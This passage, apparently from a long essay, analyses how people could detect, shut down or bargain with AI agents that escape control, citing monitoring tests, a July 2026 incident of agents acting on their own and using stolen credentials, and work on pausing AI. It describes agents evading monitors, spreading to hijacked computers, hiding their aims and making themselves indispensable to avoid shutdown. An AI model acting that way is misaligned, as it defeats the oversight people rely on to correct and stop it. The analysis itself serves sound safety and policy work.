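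OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behavior. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, it expects them to pause the activity. Detection and agreement would then take about an hour in total. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

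The hour starts only when the monitoring system detects something, so a faster shutdown would not help against attacks it misses. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its Claude Opus 4.6 risk report with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

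### Who decides that it is an emergency

Outside the company, officials would first have to agree that an incident is serious enough to justify drastic action. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practice them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in a California law and in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, but officials would need more than the term to decide how to respond to an incident.

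The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a five-level severity scale. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened. At level 3 there may be several warning signs at once, but people can still intervene. At level 4 they may start to lose that ability, because the system may be hiding what it does or working against its safeguards. An official who waits for clear proof of level 4 may therefore get it too late, or never, so it seems sensible to trigger an automatic response at level 3.

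Officials also need to know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own and are still spreading.

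Until then, the players could not settle on a response, because the best options ruled each other out. If China had ordered the attack, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They identified some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of power and water systems. But they had no list of what to unplug first and no plan for shutting down compromised machines.

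The week's delay was scripted, so it doesn't measure how long attribution would take. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The lack of a list is better evidence, because people who had worked at senior levels of government would probably have known if one existed.

### Agents on other people's machines

If copies of an agent rent servers, the hosting company can close the account. If they run on hijacked computers, each owner has to find and remove the copies, or an internet provider has to disconnect the machines. Some businesses can already buy MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", which can halt one agent or a whole company account and block the credentials an agent needs. It would be less useful against an agent that has stolen credentials elsewhere.

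Companies can move fast if they talk to each other. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the same storage account in its own investigation. The two companies connected their cases within a day. If an agent had copies in many countries, investigators might have to repeat this with hundreds of hosts, including some that don't answer.

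*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three desperate measures the United States could take alone if an agent had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each warhead would severely affect only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. The damage is very uncertain, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold and large data centers may be well shielded. The pulses might instead wreck the power grids that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

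Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but extremely hard. The 13 root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, have only 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. If these servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of their records, and a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. All these measures would only contain the agent, and people would still have to work together to find its copies without using the internet.

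Vermeer's third option is to release specialized AI programs that compete with the agent for computing power or delete it. He thinks this is more likely to work, but the idea is speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He thinks cutting power to a data center or a region would probably be better where people know which machines an agent is using. That again depends on early detection, because the agent is using the fewest machines at the start. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an agent has already gained control of significant resources.

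International plans could shorten the time governments need to reach agreement. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that international bodies extend their existing crisis procedures to AI, since they can activate these without waiting for governments to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its arrangements for financial crises to shocks caused by AI. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This gives foreign officials some reason to think the Chinese government would take a call about a rogue agent seriously.

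### What the law allows in late 2026

The European Commission has the broadest power specifically over AI models. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may ask a company to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has identified, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these powers are meant to escalate, starting with requests for documents.

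This process takes months. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the EU's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to its formal powers if those fail. The July attack led to the first test of the rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. It could presumably move faster in an emergency, but taking a model off the market doesn't stop runs inside the company that made it or affect copies that have already escaped.

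The United States has no comparable power over models in general. Its government has used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. A court can also order a company to stop something within days if someone brings a strong enough case. Neither power was designed for an agent that has escaped human control. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* says that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. No US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

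Stronger control over chips would take years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a MIRI paper, points out that once dangerous systems exist, rules about training matter less and governments have to focus on where people run them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that work only with a valid license, so authorities could cut off an agent's computing power by withholding the license. Versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to make it much harder to circumvent, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it in. Chips already in use without it would keep working for years.

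In late 2026, a developer can act within hours, the main legal powers over AI models take months to work, and the most ambitious physical controls are years away. In an emergency, governments would probably have to rely on companies to do what officials asked.

### When switching off costs too much

Even a shutdown mechanism that works perfectly is useless if nobody will accept the consequences of using it. Suppose a hospital starts using an agent to plan its staff rosters. In the first year, people can take over again with a spreadsheet and a difficult weekend of work. Five years later, the agent also orders drugs and assigns beds, the employees who used to do these jobs have left, and a sudden shutdown might kill patients.

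Let p be the probability that an agent is dangerous, H the harm it would do if people left it running, and K the cost of shutting it down. Shutting it down is worthwhile if

p × H > K

Let H be the harm from leaving a dangerous agent running, and K the harm from shutting it down. If H is 100 and K is 1, a 1 percent suspicion that the agent is dangerous is enough to justify shutting it down. If dependence on the agent raises K to 40, people have to be more than 40 percent sure, and most warnings will be weaker than that. If K rises above 100, they would leave the agent running even if they were certain it was dangerous. The people making the decision may also bear most of K themselves, as a hospital director would, while H falls on everybody. In that case, they would become unwilling to shut the agent down well before K reached 100.

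*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. If people depend on an agent so heavily that stopping it would do them unacceptable harm, it is as secure as one they are unable to stop, at least until they build an alternative. An agent that is willing to wait therefore has a reason to be useful, because usefulness makes people more dependent on it.

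People can keep K down by maintaining alternatives. In the RAND exercise, participants wanted backup systems for essential services and discussed manual controls for machines that might be compromised. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategies. Backups cost money every year, though, and a company whose rivals do without them will be tempted to drop its own.

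### Losing influence without an upstart

This kind of dependence could become permanent even if no agent seeks power, as in the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People influence economies, states and cultures partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because these systems need their work and spending. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn wages and spend them.

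If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken, and people with lower incomes have less say in what companies produce. The change may speed up because students won't spend years learning a job they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and another reason to use AI.

People could also lose influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure to use AI in creative work and even companionship, so people would have less effect on what others read and believe. Governments could also use AI to shape public opinion, making it harder for citizens to organize.

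In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well on investments or government payments while losing influence over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment could be pleasant for a long time, which would make it hard to oppose.

None of the shutdown measures fit this situation, because no single run is responsible and powering down the data centers would stop the economy.

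The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho accepts much of the mechanism but disagrees about who would gain power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that the more pressing danger is a small human elite that controls AI and no longer needs everyone else. Such companies could damage a whole country by denying it essential AI services. If he is right, there would be upstarts after all, and ordinary people could recognize them. But the upstarts would control the off switch and have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny than earlier rulers did.

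History gives some reason to doubt that it would go this far. Labor's share of American output has stayed stable for more than a century, through electricity, tractors and computers. No single party was to blame for the enormous upheaval of industrialization, yet governments responded with pensions, public education and unemployment insurance. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whom Carvalho discusses, expected in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages but not make work disappear. Carvalho himself presents his scenario as a tail risk, a severe outcome that is not the most likely one.

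Carvalho argues, as do Kulveit and colleagues, that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to harder ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work. Economists often answer that people would still specialize in whatever they are relatively best at. Carvalho thinks even that might fail, because people who expect to lose to AI may stop learning the necessary skills. Governments built welfare states partly because they feared revolution, and that fear would shrink if they no longer needed workers or soldiers.

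The mechanism seems sound if AI can replace most people's work, including physical work. It is much less clear whether the loss would be permanent, because people who can still vote, own property and run essential services could reverse course. The loss might take decades, which would give them far more time than they would have to stop a fast-growing agent, but they would have no clear signal of when to start.

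### Two agents against the same window

If an agent bids for power, we can add up how long each part of the response would take and compare the total with the window for stopping it. Suppose two agents each start with a thousandth of everyone else's strength and double it every week, which gives people about ten weeks to stop them. One runs only on its developer's machines, and staff notice it within a day. The other has spread to rented and hijacked computers in several countries, and people notice it after three weeks.

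| | Contained agent | Dispersed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 day (assumed) | 3 weeks (assumed) |
| Agreement | 1 hour (OpenAI's new rules) | 5 weeks (assumed) |
| Execution | 10 days (OpenAI in July) | 8 weeks (assumed) |
| Total response time | 11 days | 16 weeks |
| Window | 10 weeks (assumed growth) | 10 weeks (assumed growth) |

The contained agent has about 0.3 percent of everyone else's strength when staff find the last copy. It would have to double about every 27 hours to win. The dispersed agent has 26 percent when governments agree after eight weeks, and it overtakes everyone else two weeks into the hunt for its copies. People would beat it only if it doubled no faster than about every eleven days. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the hunt as having no effect until it is complete, though every copy removed would in practice slow the agent down.

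Speeding up only one part of the response is not enough in the dispersed case. People would still need about 13 weeks if they noticed the agent after a day, or 12 weeks if they took one week to agree. Doing both would reduce the total to just over nine weeks, which is barely fast enough.

A partial measure could help as much. Suppose hosting companies had arranged in advance to refuse suspicious new accounts, and once people noticed the agent, these refusals lengthened its doubling time to two weeks. The window would grow to almost 17 weeks, just long enough for the original 16-week response to succeed. Nobody knows whether such an arrangement would slow a real agent that much.

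The contained case also depends on the agent staying contained for all eleven days. If it escaped on the second day, people would still have noticed it early, but agreeing on a shutdown and carrying it out would then take longer, bringing the total to about 13 weeks. In July, agents went from setting up their new message board to running commands on Hugging Face's servers in three days, although the agents themselves were still running on OpenAI's computers.

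## The costs of acting too early

When the Utku misjudged Jean Briggs and avoided her for losing her temper, they could still take her back, but a band that killed the wrong person could not correct the mistake.

Under Boehm's account of leveling, such mistakes could easily happen. As Wrangham summarizes it, an alliance that can safely kill the most intimidating man in a group can kill any other member just as easily. It could then kill someone merely for being seen as a troublemaker, a rival or a bringer of bad luck. Wrangham writes that the men who kept bullies in check "became a power over the group" and could impose their will on anyone who didn't conform. In a recent example of such mistakes, the Gebusi killed people they took for sorcerers.

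The record is too sparse to show how often bands killed harmless people. But bands rarely had to hurry, because men like Padlu and /Twi did not become harder to kill over time. Their neighbors could wait until everyone was sure they were dangerous. In both cases, people died because of the wait. Killing someone blamed for bad luck, however early, saved no lives.

### When the levelers become the danger

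Whoever can stop any AI agent has power over everyone who depends on one. A government with that power could stop an agent copying itself across the internet, but it could also shut down an opposition party's agents and leave its own running.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that AI workers and weapons loyal to one person would remove a dictator's need for obedient soldiers and officials. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so plotters might need to control only part of an army. Forethought considers the risk much higher if a single project develops the strongest AI. It advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

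Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has a similar worry about efforts to restrain AI. He thinks a national AI regulator could judge safety while companies went on competing, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any. Regulation is much harder between rival countries. International inspectors might have to see an American company's most valuable secrets to judge whether its next model was safe, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass those secrets on. Governments might instead merge their projects, or one country might use military superiority to make the rest stop. Finding secret research would also require far more intrusive surveillance than tracking chips.

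Foragers had some protection against those among them who brought down would-be rulers. Everyone in a band could get hold of a weapon, and a man who killed without the others' agreement might be their next target. Nobody could make the same threat against an authority that controlled the only powerful AI.

### How sure people should be before they act

The earlier calculation about the hospital's agent compared shutting it down with leaving it running permanently. Often people can also wait and learn more.

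Let p be the probability that an agent is really bidding for power, L the loss if the bid succeeds, and C the cost of acting against a harmless agent. People stop a real bid with probability e if they act now and l if they wait. Assume for the moment that waiting reveals the truth, so people who wait never act against a harmless agent. Acting now then costs, on average,

p × (1 − e) × L + (1 − p) × C

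and waiting costs

p × (1 − l) × L

People should therefore act now if

p × (e − l) × L > (1 − p) × C

The following figures are invented. In each row C is 10 and e is 0.9.

| Loss if the bid succeeds (L) | Chance of stopping it later (l) | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 33% |

If waiting cuts the chance of success from 90 to 50 percent, people should act now if they think there is at least a 2.4 percent chance that the bid is real. If waiting cuts the chance of success only to 88 percent, that threshold rises to one-third, even though the loss would be just as terrible. Making the loss twenty times smaller would raise the threshold equally, because the rule multiplies the loss, L, by the drop in the chance of success, e − l. Someone arguing for immediate action therefore needs to show that people's chances are falling quickly,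 as well as how bad a takeover would be.

For foragers facing a single bully, l was nearly as high as e, so they could safely demand strong evidence before acting. Against an agent that doubles its strength every week, l could collapse within a month or two.

A low threshold means many mistakes. At 2.4 percent, people would shut down forty harmless agents for every real upstart, and would only break even. After the first twenty mistakes, many people might refuse to support another shutdown, which would lower the chance of stopping the real upstart.

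Waiting may also reveal little, because an agent that hides its aims can look just as harmless next month as it does today. Let r be the share of harmless agents that waiting would clear, and assume people act against all the others. The right side of the rule becomes (1 − p) × r × C. If r is a tenth and l is 0.88, the threshold falls from 33 percent to about 5 percent. The case for waiting is much weaker if people have no reason to expect better evidence.

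People can act on weaker suspicions if their measures do less harm when the agent is harmless. If pausing a harmless agent for an hour does 0.1 units of harm instead of 10 and works equally well, a suspicion of 0.5 percent justifies the pause even when l is 0.88. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts makes sense for this reason. Nobody can measure p for a real agent, but staff can often tell whether a pause would do little harm.

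### Why a growing agent can't promise restraint

An agent might also want more than people will give it but still prefer a deal to a fight. Political scientists have long studied why countries in this position sometimes go to war anyway.

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agree on their chances of winning should both prefer some bargain to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why they sometimes fight anyway. He describes two gunslingers with no sheriff, who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can therefore trust the other's promise not to shoot. In many games, players learn to cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round, but a gunslinger who is killed has no chance to punish the other.

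The problem gets worse when one side is growing. It can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand better ones, and both sides know this. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), uses a model of Fearon's to work out when the weakening side will attack. Let d be the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy, and Δ the amount by which the growing side's chance of winning is about to rise. If the weakening side cares enough about the long run, it will prefer to fight now when

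Δ × (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, people do better to attack now only if Δ, the coming rise in the agent's chance of winning, is more than 25 percentage points. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of beating an agent today. Fighting now is then worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent of the total, to them. If the agent's chance of winning is about to rise from 20 to 60 percent, it will soon be able to get 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, by fighting. It won't settle for less, so people can keep at most 52 percent in peace, and they do better to attack now. If its chance will rise only to 40 percent, they can keep up to 68 percent in peace and have no reason to attack.

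People could attack an agent that has done nothing wrong because of what it could demand later. A firm ceiling on its growth would keep Δ small, so the kind of limit that let forager bands wait would also make it easier for people and agents to keep a bargain.

### How the threat of early action could backfire

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out far stronger systems, which would have no need to bargain with people. He expects AI abilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, which would leave little time to renegotiate.

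Some of the obvious compromises would shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an agent immediately, and winning the right to improve itself, even within limits, would strengthen it. The two sides may also disagree about who would win, and people who are certain of winning see no reason to bargain. Tests of an AI's ability don't show how likely it is to win, and Goldstein thinks many people will assume that AI systems can never be more than obedient tools.

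People might attack a growing agent before it overtakes them, and an agent that expects this might attack first. The patient agent in the earlier example had good reason to wait, because its chance of success would rise from 10 to 20 percent in a month. But if people start removing suspicious agents so readily that it has a 60 percent chance of losing its opportunity in that month, it would do better to act at once, unless it can lower that risk by looking harmless.

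A hasty bid for dominance that fails nine times in ten might turn out quite well for people, since they would see it and probably defeat it. It would be much worse for them if the agent learned to hide better. If people can't tell an agent that is hiding its aim of dominance from a harmless one, acting early will mostly remove the agents that are bad at hiding.

A threat also stops working if it applies to every agent regardless of behavior, because an agent that expects people to delete it anyway gains nothing by behaving well. Cephu, by contrast, could win back his place by apologizing.

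To make peace more attractive, Goldstein suggests that people could limit how fast AI systems improve and prevent them from improving one another, which would keep the shift in power small. People could also let agents own property and make contracts, so that an agent would lose valuable trade by fighting. The second proposal could partly undermine the first, because an agent with property could buy chips. People might also have trouble keeping their own promises, since they could cancel an agent's rights or retrain it until it no longer wanted them. Limiting improvement seems more useful, because it would also give people longer to respond if a deal failed.

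People might also attack an agent for reasons unrelated to danger. Goldstein warns that AI systems could make tempting scapegoats as they displace workers, and that a leader in trouble at home might start a conflict with them as a distraction. Some scholars explain Argentina's part in the 1982 Falklands War this way. An agent that people blamed for unemployment would be in much the same position as a forager blamed for bad luck.

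Bargaining theory doesn't fit the agents of July 2026 very well, because they took so little notice of people that a threat or an offer might have made no difference. It would apply better to agents that had lasting goals and took notice of their opponents.

### When to pause AI development

Pausing AI development holds back harmless systems along with any dangerous ones, so C is far larger than it is for stopping one agent.

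In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people have mostly dealt with the problems of new technologies as they appeared, and that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing its details. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the company will notice and replace it. Owners already know how to guard against managers who stop answering to them, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. Money invested now will also pay for more research later. Hanson makes an exception for a technology that advances in unusually large jumps, but doubts that AI is one. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says people should usually wait for problems to "show themselves in a substantial form."

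In terms of the decision rule, Hanson expects waiting to reveal the truth and l to stay close to e. He was discussing research on AI control, which costs much less than a pause, and his case was reasonable in 2022, when no machine-learning system seemed to him "remotely inclined to mount a coup." Since July 2026, people have had much of the concrete detail he wanted to wait for. Saving money also helps less when time is short. At 5 percent interest, it grows by 63 percent in ten years but only 5 percent in one. Insurance works only if somebody is left to pay the claim. Steady doubling can also close a window quickly without any sudden jump.

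Other people want a pause but would save it for the right moment. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) recalls a 2023 argument for delaying a pause until AI is good enough to help with alignment research. Even a six-month pause could then be worth a great deal.

A pause that starts early may also run out too soon, because somebody will probably keep working in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped after

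8 months × log₂(10)

or a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. Secret projects might progress more slowly than this during a pause, though AI could also speed up their research. Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years is realistic, but that one lasting decades may not be.

Alexander thinks the 2023 argument has aged well and that the moment it described has come. Next year's AI would be even more helpful, but he points out that this "always argues for waiting a year," and that eventually it will be too late.

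A hypothetical example shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose a pause that starts now would give researchers a 30 percent chance of making advanced AI safe. Each year of delay raises that chance by 30 percentage points, up to 100 percent, because researchers get better help from AI. But each year also brings some risk that people lose the ability to pause, perhaps because an agent has grown too strong.

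| Pause starts | Chance that the research succeeds | Overall chance, 30% yearly risk | Overall chance, 50% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| In one year | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| In two years | 90% | 44% | 23% |
| In three years | 100% | 34% | 13% |

People do best to wait two years if the yearly risk is 30 percent, but they gain nothing by waiting if it is 50 percent. Someone who considered only how much AI could help would wait three years in either case.

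The argument for a late pause also assumes that people would use AI during the pause. Alexander describes two plans from the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the leading countries agree to let AI advance slowly, use it for alignment research and reach superintelligence within a decade or two. In Plan S, they stop improving AI and rely on ordinary human research. Waiting for more helpful AI makes sense only under something like Plan A.

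In July 2026, Alexander didn't think it was too late, but he expected a coordinated slowdown to take a long time to arrange, so people would have to start well before the last moment. He opposes a company stopping alone. He guesses that this would slow AI by less than 10 percent and that the company's researchers would probably move to its competitors.

Carlsmith also wants people to prepare, which he calls "building the brakes." He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably hold back superintelligence for several years. But even if everyone cooperates, delay could mean more deaths, because about 0.75 percent of people die each year and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. On his figures, another year of delay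 is worthwhile to someone who cares only about civilization's survival if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points, and to someone who cares only about people alive today if it cuts the risk by 1 percentage point.

The most important factor is therefore how fast the risk is falling, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses. Cutting the risk from 20 to 17 percent would easily justify the first year of a pause, but cutting it from 2.1 to 2.05 percent would not justify the tenth. For this reason, Carlsmith disagrees with people who would continue a pause until someone could prove that AI was safe.

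He also thinks that advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that democratic countries could lose their lead to authoritarian ones. That could happen if only the democracies restrained their companies, or if an international pause gave their rivals time to catch up. He still considers restraint worth serious effort, partly because the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research.

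Preparing for a pause is much easier to justify than starting one. Designing a treaty, or a way to check what a data center is running, would waste little if the danger turned out to be small. But a government could later use these controls against companies or people it disliked, so the preparations should include limits on who may use them and for what.
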